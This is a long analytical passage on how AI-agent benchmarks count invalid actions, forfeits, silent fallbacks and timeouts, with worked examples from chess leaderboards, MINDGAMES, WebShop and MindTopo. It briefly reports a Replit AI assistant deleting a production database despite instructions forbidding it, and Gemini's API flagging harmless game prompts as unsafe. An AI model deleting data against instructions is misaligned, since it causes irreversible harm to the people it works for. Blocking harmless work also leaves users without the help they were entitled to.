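A single pooled rate does not measure consistency. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results over tasks. With five runs, an agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The same formula could apply to repeated attempts from a saved position in a game, with p as the share of attempts that are valid. An agent that tried to take the apple from the closed fridge every time would score 1 for consistency, although none of its actions would be valid.

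Their experiments suggest how inconsistency might affect validity. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and customer service, and ran each task five times. The agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. Order can affect validity in games. "Open fridge" followed by "take apple from fridge" gives two valid actions, while the same commands in reverse give one refusal. The valid-action rate of an agent with unstable ordering could therefore vary from run to run, and publishing only the average would hide this.

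The rate can be misleading about safety. In most games, an invalid action does little damage because the environment rejects it and the agent loses a turn. The worst failures are often commands that the system carries out. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A check of executability would count that deletion as valid. Rabanser and colleagues instead measure safety by how often an agent breaks a stated constraint and how severe the consequences are. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

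*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds governability and recoverability as requirements for systems that act on their surroundings or keep a memory. A game's log can help measure recoverability through the share of valid actions immediately after a refused action, which Dupty and colleagues measured in ALFWorld. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also recommends measuring an agent's whole course of action and not only its final result, which is the general argument for keeping a measure such as the valid-action rate.

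The rate is therefore best understood as a measure of one narrow kind of reliability, how often an output becomes an action. A high rate doesn't guarantee success, since an agent can fail a task for other reasons. An agent with a low rate can still succeed if it has enough spare capacity to make up for its invalid outputs, as GPT-4o did in ALFWorld.

### Invalid actions as exploration

Penalising invalid actions may discourage an agent from exploring. A player new to a text adventure does not know which verbs it accepts or which doors will open, and one way to find out is to try. A refused action can be worth the step it uses if the player learns from it that a chest needs a key. An agent that avoids any action that might be refused might never find the key.

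Some evidence supports this concern. When Wen and colleagues put the feasibility rules in the prompt and removed the checking programs, the invalid-action rate fell from 21.6% to 12.1%, but success also fell, from 88% to 84%. They suggest that such rules can make an agent overly conservative. The drop in success is only two tasks in 50, so it is weak evidence that caution lowers success.

Cui and colleagues accept that exploration and aimless play can look the same. Whether a fruitless series of actions was reasonable depends on what the agent already knew, which nobody can read directly from a model's training. They therefore look for failures that are easier to defend as errors, most clearly repetition, rather than trying to detect poor strategy automatically.

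*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its rules for labelling agents' actions. A failed command counts as exploratory if it reveals something useful, such as a missing tool or a wrong path, and the agent adapts. Further attempts along the same line without meaningful adaptation count as noise. In the kitchen, one attempt on the closed fridge could be exploratory, but an identical second attempt would be noise unless something had changed in between.

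Researchers have used different counts to measure this distinction. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts malformed commands as "invalid" and redundant steps that do not advance the task as "repetitive". Cui and colleagues flag a command only if the agent repeats its exact wording after explicit negative feedback. They do not flag an agent that tries "unlock chest" and then "open chest with key", because it is still searching for a phrase the parser accepts.

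*TIDE* calculates a loop ratio from the states an agent passes through. A cycle is a sequence of actions that returns to the state where it began, and a single action that changes nothing also counts as one. A loop is a cycle that immediately repeats the one before it. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that are in loops. If an agent makes ten moves, and four of them are consecutive attempts to take an apple from a closed fridge, the last three attempts are loops and the ratio is 30%. The loop ratio also detects an agent that opens and closes the fridge twenty times, which the valid-action rate misses because each of those actions is valid.

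The ratio can miss repeated failures. Suppose the agent alternates between "take apple from fridge" and "look" while the fridge stays closed. Each command is a separate one-step cycle, and neither matches the cycle just before it, so by this definition the ratio is zero. Counting every invalid command that has already failed in the same state would catch this pattern.

A low loop ratio does not guarantee success. Five of the 17 models in *TIDE* had a loop ratio of 0.0% in ALFWorld, and their success rates ranged from 37.9% to 83.6%. But when Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps instead of 100 in Jericho, the models that had repeated failed actions more often in the easier games tended to gain less from the extra steps (a rank correlation of −0.82). This result is only suggestive because it comes from seven models with one run each, but it fits the idea that an agent stuck in a loop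 will stay in it when given more steps.

Some first failures should still count against the agent. An agent that has just read that the fridge is closed learns nothing by trying to reach inside. Cui and colleagues address part of this problem by replaying each run with access to the game's true state. They flag any attempt to use something out of the agent's reach, and record whether the object never existed, has since disappeared, or is in a room the agent has left. These errors count even on the first attempt, because they show that the agent has lost track of its situation.

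Even a simple split between new and repeated failures makes the rate easier to interpret. Dupty and colleagues' agent with a valid-action rate of 68.0% spent 20% of its actions on exact repeats of commands that had already failed in the episode, and 12% on new failures. Even if every new failure were useful exploration, which is unlikely, the repeats would still account for a fifth of the agent's actions.

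## How forfeits for invalid moves shape rankings

In ALFWorld, a refused command uses up one of the agent's 50 steps. In many competitive games, an invalid move can lose the agent the whole game, so a small error rate can have a large effect on its win rate. Suppose an agent makes 40 moves per game, each with an independent 1% chance of being invalid, and loses at the first invalid one. It completes 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of its games. If it wins 70% of the games it completes, it wins 0.70 × 0.67, or about 47%, of all its games.

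A forfeit rule can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose a weaker agent wins only half of the games it completes but makes one invalid move in a thousand. It completes 96% of its games and wins 48% of all its games, which puts it just ahead of the stronger agent.

Retries reduce the risk of a forfeit, but how much depends on how often they are valid. If the harness allows one retry per move and the retry is independent of the first attempt, the agent with the 1% error rate completes 99.6% of its 40-move games. If only 47% of retries are valid, as with the ALFWorld agent that Dupty and colleagues studied, the same agent completes about 81%.

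### Losing to a player that moves at random

*LLM CHESS* (December 2025) shows that forfeits decided most games against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. For every move, the harness opens a new conversation in which the model can ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. A conversation can last ten turns, and the model gets three attempts per turn to give an acceptable reply. A model that reaches either limit loses the game.

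The table shows how the games ended on average for models that reason at length before answering and for those that do not.

| End of the game | 15 reasoning models | 29 non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Model lost through an instruction error | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Model lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |

The first row shows shares of all games, since each column adds up to 100%, although the paper's caption describes it as a share of losses. Instruction errors account for every loss by the reasoning models and 96% of losses by the others. The averages also leave out 35 models that scored zero because they lost every game through instruction errors. The score can't distinguish among those 35, since a model gets zero whether it forfeits on its first move or its ninetieth.

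The score counts a draw as half a win. DeepSeek-R1 won 7 games, drew 5 and forfeited 18, for a score of 32%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o won 1, drew 27 and lost 2 by checkmate, for 48%. GPT-4o was more reliable at completing games, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 79% in the 12 games it completed.

That 79% probably overstates DeepSeek-R1's ability, because a quick win leaves less time to forfeit. A further experiment gives a more cautious estimate. DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed a reply, and another GPT model combined the proposals into one answer. No game ended in a forfeit, and the score rose from 32% to 63%. The other models may have influenced the choice of moves, but GPT-4.1 Mini won no games when it both proposed the replies and combined them. Forfeits therefore probably hid much of DeepSeek-R1's chess ability.

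Across 76 models, the harness recorded 122.7 unreadable actions and 74.9 illegal moves per 1,000 moves, a split of 62% to 38%. The researchers conclude that most failures come from models that cannot call the right tools. However, the limit on attempts counts unreadable actions and illegal moves together, so the split does not show how many games models lost because of each kind of error.

A model can also have a valid-action rate of 100% in a game it forfeits. In 14% of the games that ended abnormally, the model reached the ten-turn limit, typically by repeatedly making valid requests for the board and the legal moves.

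The researchers excluded timeouts from the results against the random player but say they counted them as losses against a chess engine. But at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini timed out in 8 of 30 games against the engine's second-lowest level, and its published score of 57% covers only the other 22. Counting the timeouts as losses would lower the score to 42%.

### Current models

The models in the paper date from spring 2025 or earlier. By June 2026, the project's public *LLM Chess Leaderboard* described the stronger reasoning models of 2025 as having mastered both the instructions and the chess, and had added the engine as a harder opponent. The leaderboard also has a chart that separates the two abilities, plotting a win rate that ignores forfeits against the average share of the maximum game length that a model completes before it breaks the protocol.

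*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a separate chess leaderboard, covers newer models and has a stricter rule. A model gets one retry after an illegal move and loses if the retry is also illegal. The ratings below are from November 2026. They approximate ratings on the chess site Lichess, and a player that picks moves at random is fixed at 400. The calculation in the last column treats errors as independent.

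| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first try | 40-move games without an illegal try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 38 | 97.2% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4 (no thinking) | 292 | 202 | 95.2% | 14% |

Forfeit rules can still matter for the strongest models. If the first illegal move lost the game, Claude Fable 5.2 would forfeit about half of its 40-move games, though its exact rate is uncertain because the number of games is small. Even GPT-6 Astra would forfeit nearly one in five.

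Claude Opus 4 is rated below the random mover, although 95% of its first tries are legal. *LLM CHESS* shows that a random mover seldom checkmates anyone, so forfeits are a more likely explanation for this rating than bad chess. But legality alone does not determine the rating. GPT-5.6 Terra on its medium setting gives legal moves 98.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Fable 5.2, yet its rating is only 567. The two models may differ in how well they correct illegal moves on the retry as well as in how well they play.

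### Four games with different error rules

The random player and the chess engine never make illegal moves, but an agent playing against other language models can win because its opponent forfeits. If the first invalid move loses the game, an agent that makes no invalid moves but loses every game played to the end would still win 87% of 40-move games against an opponent that makes an invalid move 5% of the time.

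The *MINDGAMES* competition, which drew 944 agents from 76 teams, offers the most detailed evidence of this effect. In the first stage, from July to October 2025, teams could revise their agents while competing on an open ladder. The organisers then reset the ratings for a final stage of 4,264 games. The Efficient division admitted only open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other division had no size limit. The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, a system that estimates each player's skill and changes the estimate most after a surprising result. TrueSkill uses only the result, so a win by forfeit counts the same as a win by good play.

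| Game | Players | Penalty for an invalid action | Games with an error, first stage | Games with an error, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | None: the harness plays "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Loss after two in a row | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | Immediate loss for an illegal clue | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6, on two sides | Elimination after two invalid votes in a row; silent correction for the Doctor and Detective | 77.9% | 50.3% |

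These rates depend on the error rules as well as the difficulty of the games, most obviously in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the final stage of Colonel Blotto, 114 of the 125 recorded errors were badly formed inputs, and the other 11 were illegal troop allocations. In Codenames, all 339 errors were illegal clues.

The organisers consider the Prisoner's Dilemma and Colonel Blotto rankings fairly easy to interpret, but think the Codenames ranking reflects both strategy and error avoidance. In Secret Mafia, they identify an "error-survival confound": an agent can rise in the ranking by staying in the game while others fail. Their main evidence is the record of team RLGaming's agent, which ranked first in the Efficient division. It made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one other player made an error in 129 of those games.

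### Who benefits from another player's error

In a two-player game, a forfeit gives the opponent a win. In the Efficient division of Colonel Blotto, team Corleone's agent won 73 of its 183 games (40%), but 71 of those wins came from opponents' forfeits. It won only 2 of the 112 games that reached a normal end. The published counts imply that all 71 forfeits came from team Odyssean's agent, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games.

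TrueSkill limited the effect of forfeits on the rankings because a win over a weak opponent adds little to a rating. Corleone's agent finished with a rating of 17.4 and RLGaming's with 29.8, although their win rates were only eight percentage points apart.

In team games, an agent can also lose because of a teammate's error. The organisers call the errors an agent witnessed "opponent" errors, but the counts include those of teammates. The five agents in the Efficient division of Codenames caused 43 errors and witnessed 129, exactly three times as many, so each illegal clue was counted once for each of the three other players. One of those three was the offender's teammate and lost the game too. On average, a third of the errors an agent witnessed in Codenames made it lose a game.

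Secret Mafia has less even sides, with two Mafia members against four villagers (including the Doctor and Detective). On average, more than two of an agent's five fellow players are on its own side, and an invalid vote can remove an ally as easily as an enemy. The errors that RLGaming's agent saw in 129 games can't all have helped it.

Avoiding errors does not explain the order at the top of the Mafia ranking either. Odyssean's agent made no errors in 106 games, but it finished third and won 46% of them. RLGaming's agent made four errors and won 73% of its games. The difference must come from something else, such as skill or luck in role assignment. Errors probably matter more lower in the ranking, where Order of the Phoenix's agent erred in 111 of its 132 games and won 14%.

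### Why the top Mafia agents had only one clean game

Almost half of all Secret Mafia games in the final stage were error-free, yet each of the top five agents in the Efficient division had exactly one such game. This is partly because these agents kept playing each other. Only seven agents qualified in the division, and together they filled 798 seats, enough for 133 six-player games. RLGaming's agent played in 130 of these games and the error-prone Phoenix agent in 132, so the one error-free game was probably the same game for all five.

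The error rate could have been much lower in the other 749 games of the final stage. If 132 of the 133 Efficient games contained an error, a rate of 42% in the others would produce the overall rate of 50.3%.

The two figures may also count different things. The overall rate counts 444 games with errors, exactly the sum of 399 recorded for invalid moves and 45 for attempts to protect a player who was already out. This suggests that the log gives one reason per game. The figures for individual agents also include every Doctor or Detective action that the harness silently corrected. If only fatal errors are counted, the RLGaming agent's rate is 47% to 50% (61 to 65 of its 130 games), almost the same as the overall rate.

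The organisers state that the overall rate includes corrected errors, which would make the shared games the main explanation. But the exact match between the reasons and the number of games suggests otherwise. The organisers have released the records of all 29,571 games, so other researchers could settle this by counting fatal and corrected errors separately in each division.

Under either explanation, the agents' win rates come almost entirely from games with at least one error. One game without errors is not enough to tell how RLGaming's agent would perform against players that follow the rules.

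### Two warning signs

*MINDGAMES* proposes two signs that a ranking may reward survival more than strategy: more than roughly 30% of games contain an error, and the median game that ends through an error lasts less than half its expected length. When both signs are present, the paper advises reading the ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures. This is plausible because frequent errors decide many games and early ones leave little time for strategy.

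The four games only weakly support the exact thresholds. Their final-stage error rates were 0%, 8.5%, 38.6% and 50.3%, so a threshold of 10% or 35% would have sorted them the same way. Colonel Blotto's first-stage error rate of 16.5% narrows the range slightly. The organisers also chose the thresholds to match a judgement they had already made about these games. Testing the thresholds would require other games, preferably with error rates between 17% and 38%.

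The sign about length is harder to apply. The paper reports the average number of turns before a failure, not the median, and only for top models. In Secret Mafia the average was fewer than three turns, well below half of the 8 to 12 that the organisers expect. But players in the final stage took only 5.4 turns on average, partly because errors cut games short, and three turns is more than half of that. In Colonel Blotto, failures came after three or four turns of a match that can last nine rounds. Colonel Blotto would therefore show this sign even though the organisers consider it reliable, and only its low error rate keeps it from meeting both conditions.

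An average across all agents in a game can also hide large differences between them. Only 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games had an error, but 39% of those played by Corleone's agent did. Applying the 30% threshold to each agent's own games would flag Corleone's agent but not the one from the team In2AI, whose 98 games included a single error. Even then, the effect of forfeits grows steadily with their frequency instead of starting at a threshold. An agent that wins half of its completed games and never forfeits will win 55% overall if its opponents forfeit 10% of the time, and 65% if they forfeit 30% of the time.

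### A fixed set of opponents

As a remedy, the organisers released a reference set of opponents that had strong results and made relatively few errors. It contains three agents for Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games against them, 96 of which are Secret Mafia. The schedule balances seats and roles, and fixed random seeds give each newcomer the same setup. Only the newcomer's rating changes, so two teams that test their agents months apart can compare the results.

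The set should almost eliminate the problem in Colonel Blotto, where the three reference agents made no errors in 446 games. It offers less protection in Codenames, where the same agents gave illegal clues in 6%, 9% and 25% of their games. One illegal clue ends the game, so if the three agents fill the other seats and behave as before, their errors will end about 39% of a newcomer's games, roughly the sum of the three rates. That is lower than the 58% in the division's own games (43 of 74), but still above the organisers' warning threshold.

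In Secret Mafia, the reference agents' forfeit rates range from 0% to 9%. At those rates, one of them would make a fatal error in about a fifth of games, compared with about half in the final stage. The organisers duplicate one of the four agents in each game to fill the six seats. They advise treating the resulting rating as an estimate that applies only to these opponents.

A small fixed set of opponents has other drawbacks. The organisers put the margin of error at about 10 percentage points for the 96 Mafia games and 18 for the 30 Blotto games. Developers can also tune an agent to beat known opponents without making it better in general, and several teams in the competition reported this kind of overfitting during training. The reference agents are small models from 2025, so a strong current model might beat them nearly every time, and its score would then be of little use for comparing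 it with its peers.

### Whether an invalid move should lose the game

The case for forfeits is that following the rules is part of playing. In human chess, a second illegal move normally loses the game under the rules of the international federation, FIDE. If a harness let models correct every error without penalty, a model that needed constant correction could rank above one that didn't, and the ranking would mislead users who had to rely on that model without such a harness.

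Forfeits also give developers a reason to fix errors. Between the two stages of *MINDGAMES*, the share of Codenames games with an error fell from 85% to 39%, though this may overstate the improvement because only qualifying teams reached the final stage. In2AI built a validator that ended a training game at the first violation and recorded its type, so that the model could learn from the penalty. The team STARS had its agent write code to check clues against the words on the board, but the agent still gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 games.

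The argument against counting forfeits in the win rate is that it then combines two abilities, making valid moves and choosing good ones, in proportions that depend on the harness. A forfeit may also have little to do with knowledge of the rules, as when Qwen 3.7 Max lost Chinese chess endgames by giving no command. A developer can't tell from the win rate alone whether the agent needs a better output format or a better strategy.

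A benchmark can keep the forfeit penalty and still report the ability to make valid moves separately from the ability to play well. Yao and colleagues partly do this by giving the share of games lost through illegal moves. *MINDGAMES* recommends separating clean games from those affected by forfeits, and listing an agent's own forfeits and those of other players beside its rating. Results from clean games need some caution, because the sample over-represents short games and may be very small.

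## What happens when invalid actions are silently discarded or replaced

If the harness discards an invalid action or replaces it with another, the results may not show that anything went wrong, whereas a forfeit appears as a lost game.

An invalid action can go unreported at three points, with different consequences. The harness may not return an error to the agent, the log may omit the failure, or the researchers may leave logged failures out of the published rate.

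| Form of silence | Later behaviour | Valid-action rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is not told | The agent may repeat the command, or act as if it had worked | Falls if one error leads to others | Falls if the errors use up steps |
| The log has no record | No change | Nobody can calculate it, or it comes out at 100% | No change, but nobody can tell how much of it a fallback action earned |
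| The published rate leaves errors out | No change | Too high | No change, unless the score leaves out the same actions |

In the kitchen, suppose the agent sends "take apple from fridge" while the fridge is closed. The harness drops the command and sends the same description of the room again. If the agent takes this to mean it now has the apple, it will send "put apple on table", and that command will fail too, so one mistake uses two steps and produces two invalid actions.

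A vague error message may help an agent little more than no message at all. Dupty and colleagues show an ALFWorld agent that had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. It picked up the mug, then kept issuing a command for the place where it already was. ALFWorld returned "Nothing happens." on 31 of the 50 steps, and the agent never cooled the mug.

Replacing an action can also confuse an agent about what it chose. BALROG's prompt presents past actions to the model as its own earlier messages. If a harness with this layout replaced an invalid action with "north" and kept only the replacement, the model would read a transcript in which it had chosen to go north. Paglieri and colleagues reduce this risk by telling the agent that its action was invalid.

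Leaving invalid actions out of the log doesn't affect the agent, but it affects everyone who uses the log later. If the log lists only the commands that the environment carried out, every agent has a valid-action rate of 100%. Anyone who trains a new model on the log also trains it on any moves the harness substituted for invalid ones.

### How leaving out invalid actions can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents each propose 100 actions, and a strong player then judges which of the valid ones were good.

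| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 100 | 100 |
| Valid actions | 60 | 95 |
| Good actions | 45 | 62 |
| Good actions as a share of valid ones | 75% | 65% |
| Good actions as a share of all proposed | 45% | 62% |

Agent A leads agent B by ten points, 75% to 65%, if only valid actions count, but B leads by 17 points if all proposals count. Both calculations are correct. The share of all proposals that are good equals the valid-action rate multiplied by the share of valid actions that are good, which for A is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. Publishing only the 75% and 65% omits A's low valid-action rate.

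If only valid actions are compared, the agents may also be judged on different positions. Suppose 60 of the 100 positions are easy and 40 are hard, and all of A's invalid actions come in the hard ones. A then has 45 good actions in the 60 easy positions, or 75%. B might have 48 good actions in the same easy positions, or 80%, and 14 good actions among 35 valid ones in the hard positions, or 40%. B is better in both kinds of position, and its combined figure is lower only because it includes hard positions that A's figure leaves out. This is a selection effect, because the difficulty of a position affects both whether an action is counted and how good it is likely to be.

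A developer who expects to fix the errors may still want the figure for valid actions. If a better parser made all 40 of A's invalid actions valid, between 45% and 85% of A's actions would be good. A would match B's current 62% if 17 of those 40 were good. Whether A would reach 17 depends on why the actions failed. A lenient parser might recover most of them if they were good moves in the wrong format, but if A had tracked the position incorrectly, its corrected moves would probably be worse than its usual ones.

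### Credit earned by a fallback action

If the harness replaces invalid actions, the agent also gets credit for moves it did not choose. Suppose the fallback is good half the time. On average, A then gains 20 good moves from its 40 invalid actions, and B gains 2.5 from its five. A's apparent total rises from 45 to 65 and B's from 62 to 64.5, which puts A slightly ahead even though its own decisions have not improved. In this example, A leads whenever the fallback is good more than about 49% of the time.

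In the Prisoner's Dilemma of *MINDGAMES*, three players exchange messages, then each privately decides whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. The harness replaced invalid decisions with "cooperate", and the organisers recorded no errors in 7,556 games. They attribute this partly to the simplicity of the choice and partly to the default. The published error rate doesn't show how much each contributed, because an agent would have a rate of 0% whether it wrote every decision correctly or never wrote a readable one.

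How well the default action scores depends on the other players. The reward rule gives +1 to whoever has the highest total payoff, including anyone who ties for it, and −1 to everyone else. An agent that produced only noise would therefore tie for first with two players who always cooperated. Three such agents playing each other would all receive +1. Against a player that always defected, the same agent would finish behind. The substitution can also mislead the other players, who may respond with trust to an agent that meant to defect but misspelled the command.

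The organisers' released logs contain the exact text of every invalid action, so other researchers could count the decisions that lack the required tags. The count should exclude the message phases, where any text is valid. If an agent sent one message per decision, including the messages would give it a valid-action rate of at least 50%, even if all its decisions were unreadable. Until someone makes this count, the 0% is weak support for the organisers' view that the ranking in this game is easy to interpret, although the short format makes that view plausible.

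A substituted "cooperate" would matter even more where researchers use moves to describe an agent's character. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 games of mixed cooperation and conflict to compare what agents do, what they say and what reasons they give. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. If it had garbled that last move in a harness that defaults to "cooperate", the record would have shown ten rounds of cooperation. The *M3-BENCH* log format records the action an agent gives separately from the actions that take effect. Comparing the two would reveal a replacement, as long as the first entry keeps the agent's original text.

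### When doing nothing scores well

Doing nothing looks like a neutral fallback, but in some games it is the most profitable choice. The Volunteer's Dilemma in *M3-BENCH* has five players. If at least one volunteers, everyone receives 8 points, and each volunteer pays 3 of them. A player who does nothing while another volunteers therefore gets 8 points, and the volunteer keeps 5. (If nobody volunteers, everyone gets zero.)

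The benchmark's Public Goods Game also rewards inaction. Each of five players starts a round with 10 points, and the group equally divides 1.6 times the total its members contribute. When the other four contribute everything, a player who contributes nothing ends the round with 22.8 points, compared with 16 for contributing everything too. A harness that treated an unreadable reply as a zero contribution would give the agent the higher score for its error.

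A fallback that substitutes random legal moves can also solve some tasks by chance. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on spatial puzzles and measured how often random legal moves solve them within the step limit. In Untangle, where the agent moves the ends of ropes on a pegboard until no ropes cross, random legal moves solved 2.67% of 300 puzzles, or about eight. Four of the models solved fewer, and a fifth solved the same number.

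One of the four models, InternVL3.5-241B, solved no puzzles. In all of its failures that Ge and colleagues sampled, the reply broke off partway. If the rest were similar, a harness that played a random legal move for each broken reply would have credited the model with about eight solved puzzles and put it ahead of the other three. In the other four planning tasks, random moves never succeeded, so the same fallback would have added no successes.

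Researchers can measure how well the fallback scores on its own by running a dummy agent whose every reply is unreadable. That score is a baseline for the scores of real agents. Counting every replaced output as invalid, as Zhao and colleagues do, keeps the fallback from inflating the valid-action rate, but does not remove its effect on a task score that depends on the fallback's actions.

### Two invalid-action rates for WebShop

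WebShop, a simulated online shop, ignores clicks on anything that isn't on the current page and returns the same page without a message. Two studies from 2026 handled this differently and obtained very different rates.

| | Dupty and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as invalid | An output with no well-formed action | Any operation that the shop refuses |
| What the agent sees after an unavailable click | The same page | "Invalid action!" |
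| Agent | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, after training in WebShop | GPT-4o, without further training |
| Tasks | Evaluation tasks | 50 training tasks |
| Invalid actions | 0.14% and 0.09%, for two training methods | 20.8% (50 of 240) |

Most of the difference could come from how the two studies define a valid action. Dupty and colleagues count a click on a missing button as valid because it is well formed, while Wen and colleagues count it as invalid because their added software reports it. Wen and colleagues' system kept only two of the checking programs it derived for WebShop. One tests whether the current page allows a search, and the other tests whether the page contains what the agent is trying to click. Most of the refusals were therefore probably for unavailable searches and clicks, which Dupty and colleagues do not count as invalid.

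The two definitions can give very different rates for the same log. If, of 100 outputs, one contains no command, 20 are clicks on missing buttons and 79 work, the valid-action rate is 99% under the first definition and 79% under the second.

Another measure limits how many ignored clicks the lower rates could leave out. Dupty and colleagues also report the share of steps that repeat an earlier action or bring back an earlier page, which was 43.25% for the existing training method, GiGPO, and 40.83% for their own. An ignored click always brings back the same page, so these figures are upper limits on the share of steps that were ignored clicks. The true share is probably much lower, because a shopper who goes back to the search results to open another product also repeats a page.

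The new training method penalises any step that brings back an earlier page, so it discourages ignored clicks even though the invalid-action rate doesn't count them. It cut repetition from 45.31% to 11.53% in ALFWorld but hardly changed it in WebShop. Without a count of ignored clicks, we can't tell whether WebShop had few to remove or the agents kept making them.

Even with a shared definition, the rates would describe different situations, because the agents, training and tasks differ. Dupty and colleagues' prompt also lists the available actions at every step, which should prevent many bad clicks. The feedback differs too. An agent that reads "Invalid action!" can try something else at once, so the extra software in the other study may have changed how many errors occurred as well as how they were counted.

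A fairer comparison would require a recount, which both groups could do. Wen and colleagues store the reason for each refusal, so they could separate malformed outputs from unavailable clicks. The harness in the other study already has a list of available actions and could check each click against it.

### What an invalid action costs

How a harness handles errors also affects the task score. BALROG reports each error to the agent and logs it, so the agent can use the feedback to correct itself and researchers can count the errors afterwards. But the fallback action may change the state of the game, and the benchmark's main tables give only average progress, so they don't show how many of a model's moves the harness chose.

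In Ge and colleagues' setup, an illegal action leaves the state unchanged but still counts as one step. The agent receives the instructions and a picture of the board at each step, and may also keep earlier pictures and actions. It has to recognise that the picture has not changed to notice that its action was rejected.

The effect of that lost step varies greatly, even within one game. In Swap, the agent rearranges lettered blocks by exchanging one at a time with an empty cell. The shortest solutions to the easy puzzles take 11 to 18 moves, and the agent gets 20% more than the minimum, rounded up. That leaves three or four spare steps, so five illegal moves make any easy puzzle impossible to finish. The hard puzzles need 40 to 44 moves and allow 75, so an agent could make 31 illegal moves, about two in every five, and still succeed.

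GPT-6 Astra matches human players on the easy Swap puzzles but solves only 51% of all Swap puzzles, so it must fail nearly all the hard ones. We can't tell from its success rate whether it failed because it used its spare steps on illegal moves or because it never found a solution. Illegal moves would be easy to make, since only eight of the 24 blocks on a hard board can move at any time.

Ge and colleagues provide some of the missing information for two other models by assigning one main cause to each failure in a sample. They attribute 29.1% of InternVL3.5-241B's planning failures and 0.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's to violations of the environment's dynamics. Because each failure has only one label, these percentages are not rates of illegal actions, but they suggest that the two models need different improvements.

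An illegal move that is refused can't help the agent reach the goal. In a separate *MindTopo* experiment, Ge and colleagues had six video generators produce solutions to three of the puzzles, with no game engine to block illegal steps. One generator ended 35.2% of its videos of a pipe-connecting puzzle with a solved board, but none of the 1,890 videos passed every check for legal states and moves. A score based only on the final picture would have counted many of them as successes.

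A stricter policy is to score an episode zero if it contains any invalid action. This prevents an agent from getting credit for errors, but it can also discard a lot of good play. If 98% of an agent's actions were valid and its errors were independent, about 64% of its 50-step episodes would score zero.

Scoring an invalid action as zero makes sense only where zero is the worst possible result, as it is after Xie and colleagues convert the results of their games to a common scale from 0 to 1. In the Inspection Game in *M3-BENCH*, a player who breaks a rule and gets caught receives −2 points. If invalid actions scored zero there, a player who expected to be caught would do better to submit one.

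### The case for quiet handling

The most obvious practical advantage of silently discarding or replacing invalid actions is that long games can continue. Paglieri and colleagues defend their fallback actions by saying that the interaction stays "continuous and robust". One of their games, NetHack, takes between 10,000 and 100,000 turns to complete. If the first invalid action ended the game, an agent with 99.9% valid actions would have about one chance in 22,000 of reaching turn 10,000. The benchmark would then provide almost no information about how well agents explore or plan.

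Giving the agent no error message can also be realistic. Many real interfaces ignore a click on a disabled button, and a person notices only because the page stays the same. An agent that depends on the words "Invalid action!" might do well in a modified WebShop and then get stuck on a real website. Keeping the original behaviour tests whether the agent can notice that nothing happened. Explicit feedback may also do harm if a failed move in the transcript makes the model more likely to repeat it.

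These arguments support continuing the episode after an error, and sometimes not telling the agent about it, but they don't support leaving the error out of the log or the published rate. A harness can show the agent an unchanged page, as a real shop would, and still record that the agent tried to click a button that wasn't there.

### Timeouts and failed requests

Sometimes the harness requests an action but gets no usable reply because a time limit passes or the request fails. Researchers must then decide whether to count the failure, exclude it or try again. Fairness depends mainly on whether the model's own behaviour could have caused the failure.

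If the model's host has an outage, resending the request from the same state is fair because the model gains no advantage. Restarting the episode is less fair because it gives a fresh start to an agent that may have been losing. Outages are also more likely to interrupt long episodes, so an agent that often gets stuck would get more restarts than one that finishes quickly.

A timeout should usually count as a failure if the model ran out of time because it reasoned for too long. Suppose an agent times out in 20 of 100 episodes and succeeds in 48 of the other 80. Its success rate is 48% if the timeouts count as failures and 60% if the researchers exclude them. Repeating the 20 episodes until each one finishes would also give about 60% if the timeouts were random, because the final count would include only episodes in which the agent was fast enough. A user with a real deadline would see a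 48% success rate. Excluding o4-mini's timeouts raised its chess score in the same way.

The same reasoning applies to limits on reply length. Ge and colleagues treat InternVL3.5-241B's unfinished answers in Untangle as failures. Repeating those requests would probably have changed little, because the researchers set the model to choose its most probable next word every time.

Retries are less of a concern when the failing component is not the one under test. Xie and colleagues use a separate language model as a judge to rate the agents' stated reasons. If the judge's output does not fit the required format, the harness reruns it up to two times. These retries give the agents no extra chances to act, though they could affect the scores if the judge failed more often on one agent's text.

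Failures caused by safety filters are harder to classify. In BALROG, the Gemini models completed no TextWorld tasks because Google's API flagged the prompts as unsafe, although Paglieri and colleagues say the prompts raised no real safety concerns. They kept the 0% in the overall average and say it partly explains why Gemini-1.5-Pro finished behind other large models. BALROG weights its six environments equally, so leaving out that zero would raise the model's average by a fifth.

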